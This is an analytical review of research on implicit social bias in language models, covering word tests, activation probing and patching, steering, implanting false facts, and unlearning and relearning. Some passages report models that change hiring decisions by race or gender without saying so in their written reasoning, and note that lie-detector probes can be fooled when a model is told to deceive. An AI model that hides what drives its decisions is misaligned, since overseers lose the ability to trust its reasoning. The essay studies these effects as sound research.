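Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave Bai and colleagues' word test to models from four companies, with and without this reasoning. They tested the 15 stereotypes that had shown the most consistent bias, 50 times each.

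| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The scores fell sharply for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and hardly changed for the other two. Scores fell most for associations between race and guilt and least for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many uses unrelated to people.

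Reasoning might simply make a model rely less on which words go together. To check this, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. "Cause" often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any of the models, so its effect on the OpenAI and Anthropic scores seems to be specific to social stereotypes.

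The Claude result is the most useful because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models. Claude's weights were the same in both conditions, so its low score with reasoning can't be due to deletion. Apsel and Jones suggest that when Claude reasons, it may either use its egalitarian values from the start or come up with the stereotyped answer and then suppress it. The second would be masking in a fairly literal sense, and reading the reasoning might help show which one happens.

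Even if Claude suppresses a first answer, we shouldn't assume that the first answer is what it really believes. A person who notices that she has put "Julia" next to every word about housework, and changes some of those answers, may be correcting a habit she doesn't endorse. A critic could reply that reasoning just gives the model time to recognise a famous test of bias. To decide between these explanations, researchers could check whether reasoning also reduces the bias in tasks that look nothing like a test, such as ranking long and varied CVs.

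The effect may not be general, either. When Grok 4.1 assigned people to roles in *Redirected, Not Removed*, it scored 0.89 without reasoning and 0.96 with it, though that prompt asked for society's views. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on some direct tests.

### Is there anything implicit about these tests?

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words using two keys, each assigned to two categories. If someone sorts "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, that person presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. Because people work quickly, they have little time to think about how their answers will look.

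Models have no comparable reaction time, because a typical language model puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the pairing is familiar or strange. The word test records which name the model chooses to write rather than how fast it responds, so it is closer to a questionnaire with an unusual question. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with human ones, and say that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious or unconscious.

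*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a similar test in which 24 models sorted positive and negative words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". There were no reaction times, so the researchers used the probability of each choice, and they ask readers to treat the scores as explicit associations between meanings. That interpretation seems right for the word test too. Probabilities can show how strongly a model prefers one answer, but not that it reached the answer by an automatic process that a more careful one would have overruled.

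The Straattaal study warns that an indirect task may not measure an implicit attitude, and adds that a direct question can get an automatic answer. It gave models both the word test and a direct rating task. In the word test, the models associated this way of speaking Dutch with migrants, and the association was strongest in large, new models. The association also appeared in their direct ratings, in a pattern similar to that of the human participants. In this case, the word test didn't reveal anything that direct questions would have missed.

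In language models, the closest match to the human distinction between automatic and deliberate thought may be the difference between answering immediately and reasoning first. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.1 has something like an implicit bias, because the stereotype is strong in its immediate answers but weak when it reasons first. Llama 3.3 doesn't, at least on the word test, because its answers were just as stereotyped when it thought step by step. Calling Claude's bias implicit in this sense describes when the bias appears, but doesn't settle whether it is a belief.

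### Have the results been stable enough for belief?

A belief should persist when the prompt is reworded. To avoid results that depended on a single phrasing, Bai and colleagues used several templates, shuffled the words and added synonyms. Hofmann and colleagues also used several prompts. On average, the biases remained.

However, the same average word score can come from stable or very unstable answers. A model would average 0.4 if it scored 0.4 every time, or if it scored 1 in 70% of runs and −1, which reverses the stereotype, in the other 30%. Kondapally and colleagues asked for each rating five times and kept the most common answer. This makes the ratings more reliable but removes the disagreements that would show how stable the answers are.

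Some evidence suggests that wording matters a lot. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word scores with associations in OpenAI's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. The correlation was only 0.36 across individual prompts, but it rose to 0.72 when the researchers averaged over the prompts for each stereotype. Averaging reveals a tendency that individual prompts obscure, but a model makes each decision in response to an individual prompt.

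Changing the type of task had larger effects. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person instead of two, and the same was broadly true of dialect ratings. In both cases the models still leaned the same way, so these results are compatible with a weak but stable preference. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, GPT-5.4-mini's scores ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 across tasks, which is less compatible with a stable preference. But the tasks also covered different traits and situations. A model could consistently believe one stereotype and reject another, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself about any particular claim.

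The studies therefore show that many models have stereotyped tendencies that persist across small changes in a single task. They haven't shown that these tendencies are stable across different tasks, as a full belief would require. In-between belief may be a fair description of some models, but even that description requires evidence that the tendencies concern the same claim.

Researchers could get this evidence by testing one claim, such as that women are worse managers than men, with every kind of task in a dispositionalist's profile of the belief, including rankings, career advice and predictions. Each question would need dozens of wordings, a fresh conversation for every answer, and matched questions about men. A model that believed the claim should favour men in all of these tasks and rarely reverse itself when the wording changed. If the model had only learned to connect women's names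 with weddings, the gap between men and women should be large in the word test and mostly disappear when the model judged a manager with a detailed record.

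## Measurements inside models

A model that believes women are worse managers can give the same answers as one that has only learned to associate "Ben" with "management". Researchers can look for the difference in a model's activations if its weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

### Probing, patching and steering

Suppose researchers run a hiring model on 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and save its activations for each one. They train a probe on the activations from 800 applications to tell the women's from the men's, then test it on the other 200. If the probe gets 195 right, the activations carry information about the applicant's sex, but the model's hiring decisions might not depend on that information.

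Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on Julia's application and save its activations. They then run it on Ben's, which is identical apart from the name, and overwrite the activations for "Ben" at one layer with those for "Julia". If the probability that the model recommends Ben falls from 70% to 55%, something that differs between the two names at that layer affects the decision. Patching doesn't reveal what that difference is. It could be the information that Julia is a woman, or it could be a low estimate of her ability.

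Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction and seeing how its behaviour changes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" to get a direction for expertise. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 111 résumés for an IT job. Without steering, the model approved 49.6% of the candidates. It approved 74.6% when they pushed its activations towards expertise and 24.8% when they pushed the other way.

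Steering Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut its approvals from 95.3% to 41.2%. This shows that the expertise direction can affect the model's decisions, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller found that the model relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork.

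### Is "black" a race or a colour?

Sun and colleagues used patching to explain why Llama 3 rejects openly racist statements but pairs "black" with bad words. They wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched versions. In one version, the model has to write "black" or "white" after each of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each colour once. In the other, it has to say whether it agrees that one of the colours is more related to grenades and the other to walkmans. Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or for good and bad qualities.

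In the 70B model, post-training cut agreement with the stereotyped statements to 8.13% but raised stereotyped pairings to 91.4%. The high pairing score seems to reflect associations with the colours rather than a racial attitude hidden by training. When instructed to treat the words purely as colours, the post-trained model scored almost the same, at 93.6%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, it scored 38.5%, which slightly favours the Black names.

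The main result is therefore weak evidence that the model has a racial attitude. If the model linked Black people with weapons and guilt, the names should have revealed that link. The colour black has its own bad associations, as in "black magic" and "blackmail", and post-training may simply have made the model read the words as colours more consistently. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That rule is reasonable for judging how an answer could affect readers, but it is a poor test of what a model believes.

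The patching experiment supports the colour reading. The researchers gave the model the question "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color." They overwrote the activations for "something" with those for "black" or "white" from the pairing task, and calculated

race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

A positive score means the copied activations favoured the colour meaning. The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompt described the words as colours (0.189). When the original prompt described them as names, it scored −0.345. The base model scored −0.022, so its activations hardly favoured either meaning.

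Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model's safeguards activate only when it represents race. However, they patched the 8B version of Llama 3, not the 70B version that had rejected the open stereotypes. Even after post-training, the 8B model gave the biased answer to 61.1% of the explicit prompts. Any safeguards it had were weak, so it is not well suited to testing an explanation that depends on them.

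Replacing the smaller model's activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a text about race lowered its bias score from 97.3% to 71.2%. By stereotype, it fell from 100% to 82.5% for guilt, from 100% to 75% for bad qualities, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. Each figure is an average over 40 prompts, so the weapons result amounts to about 23 out of 40, which a model with no leaning could easily produce. The other two results are too high for chance to be a good explanation.

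The remaining 71.2% could reflect either a racial association or a replacement that only partly worked. Replacing activations in later layers had little or no effect, so the choice of layer matters. If the pairing task were run with names on the 8B model, a score of about 70% would point to race, while a score near 50% would suggest that most of what remained was about colour.

Sun and colleagues also trained the 8B model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races. The pairing score fell to 42.4%, and biased answers to the explicit prompts fell to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained. They conclude that awareness of race lets a model recognise and suppress its bias. But the training answers also described discrimination, such as employers applying ethics policies differently to Black and white staff, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness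 as well as to notice race. Some versions also became evasive. When the researchers trained all the layers, 16.8% of replies made a relevant positive statement without answering the question, up from 0.7%.

### What survives post-training

Researchers can also copy activations from a base model into its post-trained version. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* does this with three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using stereotypes about gender, race and profession.

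The method starts with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model's preference is the log-probability it gives the stereotyped sentence minus the log-probability it gives the other, adjusted for length. The researchers add random noise to the word "Italy", which disrupts the preference. They then restore the original activations in one place at a time and measure how much of the preference comes back:

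share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

In a hypothetical example, the original preference is 0.20, noise cuts it to 0.05, and restoring one place in the model brings it back to 0.17. Restoring that place recovers 0.12 of the 0.15 that the noise removed, or 80%.

Restoring the post-trained model with the base model's activations recovered about as much of the preference as restoring it with its own. Copying activations from the post-trained model into the base model worked equally well. The two versions must therefore represent the words in compatible ways, and the preference still depends on the same places in the model. Its strength changed only modestly after post-training. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three.

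This is strong evidence that post-training didn't delete the associations from these models. It is weaker evidence of a surviving attitude, because a model that had only learned what people write would also assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The researchers found that the preference for stereotyped sentences in OLMo 2 and Pythia, another small model, was stronger when the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the models' training text. That correlation appeared very early in pre-training, and in the smallest OLMo 2 model most of the preference formed within the first 7%.

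The choice of sentences also matters because, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah observed, post-trained models mostly write like base models when the text isn't a conversation. A test on isolated sentences might therefore find little change even if post-training had greatly changed how the Assistant treats people. Researchers could instead patch the base model's activations for "Julia" into the post-trained model while it decides, as the Assistant, whether to recommend her for a management job. If those activations lowered her chances as much as the post-trained model's own did, we would know that the surviving association affects the Assistant's decisions.

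### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to make hiring decisions about real résumés, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between these groups were close to zero. They grew when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture. In Mistral Small 24B, adding a description of Meta raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over four instructions not to discriminate, the largest gap in any model was 12 points, and with some individual instructions the gap reached 15.

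The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Post-training may have taught the models to overcorrect, but the researchers didn't test base models. Whatever the cause, these decisions are poor evidence of a hidden belief that women or Black people are less able. Many models lean the other way in word-association tests, so it is risky to predict hiring decisions from those tests.

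The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the explanations, either by searching for keywords or by having another model review them. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision flipped when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and they found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

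Claude wasn't necessarily hiding anything. It could call a short employment history promising in one case and thin in another without internally representing the inconsistency. Either way, reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find out whether someone's race affected the outcome.

Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias from four open models by editing their activations. To find a direction for race, they averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference. They did the same for gender. If v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activation is

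v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if white applicants average 5 along the direction and Black applicants average 1, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves every applicant to 3 and leaves the components at right angles to the direction unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

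The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios with more obvious clues, so the directions seem to capture something fairly general about how the models represent race.

### Why a direction for race is not a belief about race

Karvonen and Marks found a direction inside the models that separates Black applicants from white ones, and switched it off. An applicant's position along this direction represents at most that she is Black, which may be true or false of her. It doesn't represent anything about what Black people are like, so the direction isn't a racial attitude. A model needs the same information to explain what Morehouse College is or to recognise a racial slur.

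The edit works like the screen that some orchestras use at auditions. Judges who can't see the player may choose more fairly even if they still think women play worse. Karvonen and Marks make a similar point about their own method, which aims to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without necessarily erasing the models' concepts of them. For instance, a model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

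Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced bias by neutralising information about race, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding such information. They used different models and tasks, so the results don't conflict. But if representing race were itself a prejudice, adding information about race should have increased the bias. The bias depends on which other states the information affects, and how those states change the model's decisions.

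Fuentes and Mueller's direction for expertise is closer to an opinion about people, because it concerns how competent someone is. They added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to questions about work and measured how far the model's activations pointed towards expertise. The scores varied with the user's group even when the difficulty of the model's answers hardly changed. In the hiring task, the scores also varied by race and gender, but the hiring rates didn't differ significantly.

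This could be a bias that the models represent but don't express, although it doesn't closely match familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income, while Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, the differences usually shrank when the user also mentioned a relevant profession, as one would hope if the model was making a rough guess from too little information, but in Gemma-2-9B they often grew. None of these were base models, so the study can't show that training suppressed anything. And if the differences in scores never affect how a model treats anyone, they don't meet the requirement that a belief be used.

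### Can a probe find what a model takes to be true?

To find a belief about race in a language model, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents a claim about race as true. They usually look for such states by training a probe on the model's activations from true and false statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested such probes on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions classified scientific facts correctly 81% to 83% of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing.

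A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes did not ignore it entirely. But they had clearly learned something other than truth. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%.

They also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as they should. The resulting probes were right 50% to 57% of the time. In one layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These probabilities were coherent because the probe detected the word "not", even though it didn't track truth.

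Later probes do better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that much of the earlier failure was due to the models. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. A probe succeeded if it ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance, which is a low bar. To check that the probes were detecting something the model had learned, the researchers also replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. On a topic where probes had separated true from false perfectly, they then did little better than chance.

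*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a helpful explanation of the earlier failures, which is that models represent truth along two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a probe's reading is

reading = g × t + p × t × s

where g is how strongly the probe picks up a general direction for truth and p is how strongly it picks up a direction that reverses under negation. In training data without negations, s is always 1, so the reading is (g + p)t and the probe can't separate the two directions. On negated sentences the reading is (g − p)t. If p is larger than g, the probe will tend to call true sentences false. Training on both kinds of sentence lets it pick out the general direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe which took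 account of this kind of structure was 94% accurate on unambiguous statements in Llama 3 8B.

Truth probes can be quite reliable on simple, settled facts in capable models, but they are less reliable elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that models have some truth directions that work across subjects and others that work only within one. It also cites work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new material, and training on more than 40 varied datasets largely solved the problem.

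Probe results are also harder to interpret when a model is playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight existing probes on models playing characters who get facts wrong, and finds that a probe trained on plain statements can perform poorly in chats. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites evidence that when a model is told to deceive, a probe may follow the answer it was told to give instead of the real one. If researchers probed a model while it was playing a sexist foreman, a reading of "true" for his opinions might show only what the character believes.

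### Has anyone probed a stereotype?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language model represents a stereotype about people as true. Researchers have probed false facts that they trained into models, but these differ from stereotypes that a model picked up from ordinary text.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In one of its examples, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. The question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but in Dutch it chose the grandfather, which is the stereotyped answer.

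The researchers added either the correct or the stereotyped answer to many such texts and trained probes to tell the two apart. In three models, the probes' average scores were 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5. But the stereotyped answer was also the wrong answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting a contradiction with the text. Ruling this out would require stories in which the grandfather is the one struggling. In these, a probe trained on the original stories would pick out "grandfather" if it were tracking the stereotype and "grandson" if it were tracking error.

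The probes worked best in the middle layers, but the activations had their greatest estimated influence on the answer in the final layer, which was later by 36% to 53% of the model's depth. The method may account for some of that gap, because the final layer feeds directly into the output. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model uses information wherever a probe can read it.

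Tumurchuluun and colleagues also broke the activations down into thousands of features and switched off selected ones. Only 6% to 18% of the features they evaluated had effects that carried over between languages, and none had effects that carried over between kinds of stereotype. If a model believed that old people are bad with phones, switching off that belief should have an effect in Dutch as well as in English. The results look more like a collection of associations tied to particular wordings than a belief, although the technique may have split a single state into several features.

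*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026) studies BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. The paper rewrites 1,018 stereotypes in the form used for facts, so that "young people, lack, work ethic" has the same structure as "Ireland, capital, Dublin". It then adapts a method for locating facts to find the neurons most responsible for each stereotype. Suppressing those neurons substantially reduced the bias, so BERT may store stereotypes in much the same way as facts. But the prompts were stereotyped sentences with the group left blank, which test whether BERT has learned a stereotype, not whether it treats the stereotype as true.

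Researchers could test for a prejudiced belief directly by training a truth probe on settled claims and then applying it to "women are worse managers than men". The choice of training claims would be critical because a probe that tracks popular opinion can make a model appear to believe a stereotype it only knows about. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe may also track whether a claim is "socially acceptable to assert" instead of whether it is true. Such a probe would make a model appear to reject the stereotype when it had only learned that the sentence is offensive. To reduce both errors, the training claims should include popular misconceptions, unflattering truths such as "men commit most murders", and inoffensive falsehoods such as "men and women are equally tall on average".

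The researchers would then apply the probe to the stereotype, its negation and several rewordings, in both a base model and its post-trained version. They would also need to shift the model's representation of the stereotype towards "false" and check whether the model still favoured men over women with the same records. If the probe classified the stereotype as true in the post-trained model, and the shift removed the preference for men, that would be much better evidence of a persisting belief than any of these studies provides. If the probe classified the stereotype as false but the model favoured men anyway, the preference would probably have another source, such as an association that the model doesn't represent as a claim.

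## Changing models by training, and what returns

If a hiring model favours men over women with the same records, watching it make another thousand decisions will mostly confirm the bias. Researchers can learn more by training the model further. They can implant a known attitude and check whether their tests detect it, or try to remove one and see whether the biased decisions stop. They can also suppress an attitude, retrain the model a little and see what comes back.

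### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false claims and measured three parts of what they call belief depth. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model represents the claim internally in the same way as things it learned in ordinary training.

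One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. For the third part, they used truth probes.

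Researchers implanted 24 false facts in language models in three ways. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt. The second was mechanistic editing, which makes small, targeted changes to the weights associated with a fact. The third was further training on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the false fact as true.

Mechanistic editing did badly on all three measures. The prompted model used the false facts in related tasks, and standard probes classified them as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. But the model often abandoned the false facts when challenged. Training on documents did well on all three measures, unless the fact was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but spotted the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it, which looks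 like in-between belief.

The prompted model matters most for the question of prejudice. A researcher who had only the probe results would have concluded that it believed the false facts, but Slocum and colleagues conclude that it knew they were false. The model trained on documents hardly changed its answers when warned that its training was faulty. This is evidence against the objection that the prompted model believed the facts and reasonably changed its mind after the same warning. The prompted model seems to have been playing along for the length of the conversation. If so, a standard truth probe can't distinguish playing along from believing.

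The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and used a stricter probe, which looked for any direction in the model's activations that separated false from true. The probe exposed most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. A model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe picks out, because the probe may be detecting traces of the generated documents' style. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

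### What a version for stereotypes would need

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and note that values and larger systems of belief may behave differently. "Women are worse managers" is a generalisation, and some people who believe it also value women less, so the tests would need to change.

The tests of generality would have to show whether the model had learned a claim about the nature of women or only the statistic that most managers are men. Testing whether the model disregards women would require separate tests.

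Robustness tests are harder to adapt to prejudice, because post-training teaches models to back down when challenged on stereotypes about women, but not on facts such as oven temperatures. A model that drops a stereotype when challenged may just be doing what developers rewarded, whatever it believes. Researchers could get around this by implanting a claim about the people of an invented country and challenging it with evidence instead of disapproval. They would also need to implant a harmless generalisation with equally good support, to compare how readily the model gives up each claim.

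Robustness to argument is a sign that a model deeply believes a claim about cakes. For a claim about a group, resisting good evidence is also what makes the belief prejudiced, on the evidence-based accounts of prejudice. A model that revised such a claim after reading a good study might therefore have believed it just as sincerely without being prejudiced.

Researchers could compare real stereotypes with the results of these experiments. They could give one copy of a model the claim about the invented country in a prompt and train another copy on documents containing the same claim. Testing both copies would show how a shallow and a deep belief about a group score on each test. Researchers could then see whether the model's ordinary treatment of women looks more like the shallow belief or the deep one.

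### Injecting a stereotype and suppressing it

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) injected stereotypes into models to find out where the models process them. They added a new word for a country to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using short texts in which the country's people had a trait such as always being late. Another model then rated how stereotyped the first model's writing was, from 0 to 3. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average rose from 1.34 to 2.00 after the injection.

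The researchers then looked for the attention heads that pushed the model most strongly towards the stereotyped answer. Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another. Copying the activations of 30 such heads into the original model raised its score from 1.34 to 1.82, so these heads accounted for nearly three quarters of the effect.

Switching off the heads, together with a prompt designed to reduce stereotyping, lowered the score to 0.38, but the prompt alone lowered it to 0.62, so the heads matter less than the 0.38 suggests. They do still matter. In a separate test without the prompt, switching off 12 heads that only the injection had helped to identify gave a score of 0.91, compared with 1.19 for 12 heads chosen at random.

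All the other weights stayed fixed, so the injection must have used an ability to stereotype people that the model already had. The new word works a little like a slur, whose meaning includes a stereotype, and a person can know what a slur means without accepting the stereotype. The main tests were writing tasks, and a model that writes jokes about foreigners being late might still treat a foreign job applicant fairly. Tests of belief depth would help settle whether the injection produced anything like a belief.

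A low bias score after suppression doesn't show that the stereotype is gone. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that changes a model's weights to remove bias. In figures that Islam and colleagues quote, the method cut Mistral 7B's preference for gender-stereotyped sentences from 69.8% to 51.4%, where 50% means no preference. But when researchers tested treated chatbots, the answers were still much more biased if the question lacked the information needed to settle it. Choosing between two equally good applicants poses the same kind of question.

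### Unlearning a character

On the persona view, a biased answer may come from a character other than the Assistant. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to make unwanted characters hard to call up. They find the direction in a model's activations that separates a character's answers from better answers to the same questions. They then train the model so that asking for the character no longer moves its activations in that direction.

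In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for an impolite character rose from 3.7 to 100 and stayed there when the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages. A sycophantic character was harder to remove, with a score of 99.5 under ordinary prompts but 75.5 when another model made five successive attempts to bring it back.

The method doesn't aim to erase what the model knows, so an edited model may still be able to describe a rude person. Older methods can produce results that are easily mistaken for success. One made the model much less likely to reproduce particular impolite answers, but the score for the character rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was just as rude in other words. Another scored 73.7, but only 19 of its 250 answers were coherent enough to judge. A developer who trained a model not to produce specific sexist sentences could make either mistake.

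None of the five characters in the study was a bigot, but the same method could test the persona explanation. Researchers could unlearn Frank, the sexist foreman, and then have the Assistant rank matched male and female applicants. If the gap between men's and women's rankings closed, Frank and the Assistant probably drew on a common source. If it stayed, the Assistant's bias would not depend on the model's ability to play Frank. Researchers would also need to unlearn an unrelated character, such as a pirate, for comparison, because the edit does some general damage. Removing the impolite character lowered Llama's average on tests of general ability from 68.7 to 63.8.

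### Deleted or hidden?

Most research on whether unlearning deletes anything concerns facts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, examined models after training meant to make them forget certain texts. Llama 2 7B had learned from a news story that a party took place in 2005. After unlearning, it gave the year as 2004, but a probe that generated text from one of the model's later layers still gave 2005. The researchers tested their probes on questions they had left out of the probes' training.

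Part of the explanation is mathematical. In its last step, a model turns its activations into a score v for every token, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Adding the same number to every token's score leaves their probabilities unchanged. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Information can therefore be fully present in the activations but have no effect on the output, if it only raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that training can, for this reason, remove information from a model's output entirely while leaving any amount of it in the activations.

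The proof shows that this can happen, and the probes suggest that something similar often does. But representationalists count information as a belief only if it is used, so information that affects nothing is at most a potential belief. A different task or further training might bring it back into use. In one of the paper's tests, 75 steps of training on a small part of the forgotten material restored much of the rest in the models treated with existing methods.

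*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining in effect produces a new model, so its outputs are poor evidence of what the old one contained. The researchers instead left the weights unchanged and emphasised key words in the prompt. This recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as sampling varied answers did, so some of that knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

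### The matched relearning comparison

If a stereotype returns quickly after retraining, that alone is weak evidence that the model had kept it, because a capable model may learn any new generalisation quickly. We also need to know how fast a similar model would learn the stereotype for the first time.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They got the same result for multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction.

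They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model, so copying those outputs doesn't by itself make a model quick to learn Korean. Something from the bilingual model's earlier training must have survived in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it.

The same design would work for a stereotype. Suppose two hiring models each recommend the man in half of all matched pairs, but one learned the stereotype that women are worse managers in pre-training and had it suppressed in post-training, while the other never learned it. Researchers train both on examples that favour men and count how many each needs to reach the point of recommending the man 65% of the time. They repeat the test with a generalisation new to both models, that people born in spring are worse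 managers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Examples needed for the stereotype | Examples needed for the claim about spring |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the stereotype, then suppressed | 40 | 200 |
| Never learned the stereotype | 400 | 400 |

The suppressed model learns the stereotype ten times as fast. But it also learns the claim about spring twice as fast, so part of the difference comes from faster learning in general. Dividing ten by two leaves a fivefold advantage specific to the stereotype. If real models gave results like these, we would have good evidence that something had persisted.

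What survived wouldn't necessarily be a belief. An association between men and management would speed up relearning, and so would knowing what sexists say. Researchers could retrain both models only on sentences that state the stereotype, then test them on tasks not covered by the retraining. If the suppressed model also began ranking women lower and discouraging them from seeking promotion, while the other model only repeated the sentences, then a connected set of dispositions had survived, which is much closer to a belief.

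Two further results suggest that such an experiment needs careful controls. *BLUR* (2025) reports that unlearned answers partly return even when the retraining text is mostly unrelated to the subject, though related text restores more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such recoveries, so sentences with the right structure might restore an answer regardless of their topic. The claim about spring is a useful control because researchers can give it exactly the same sentence structure as the stereotype.

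### Models that never read the text

Keeping a model from learning something is very different from suppressing it afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology, which made up over 8% of the main training set in the strictest version. The models stayed largely ignorant through 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But it would be hard to find a model that had never learned a common stereotype.

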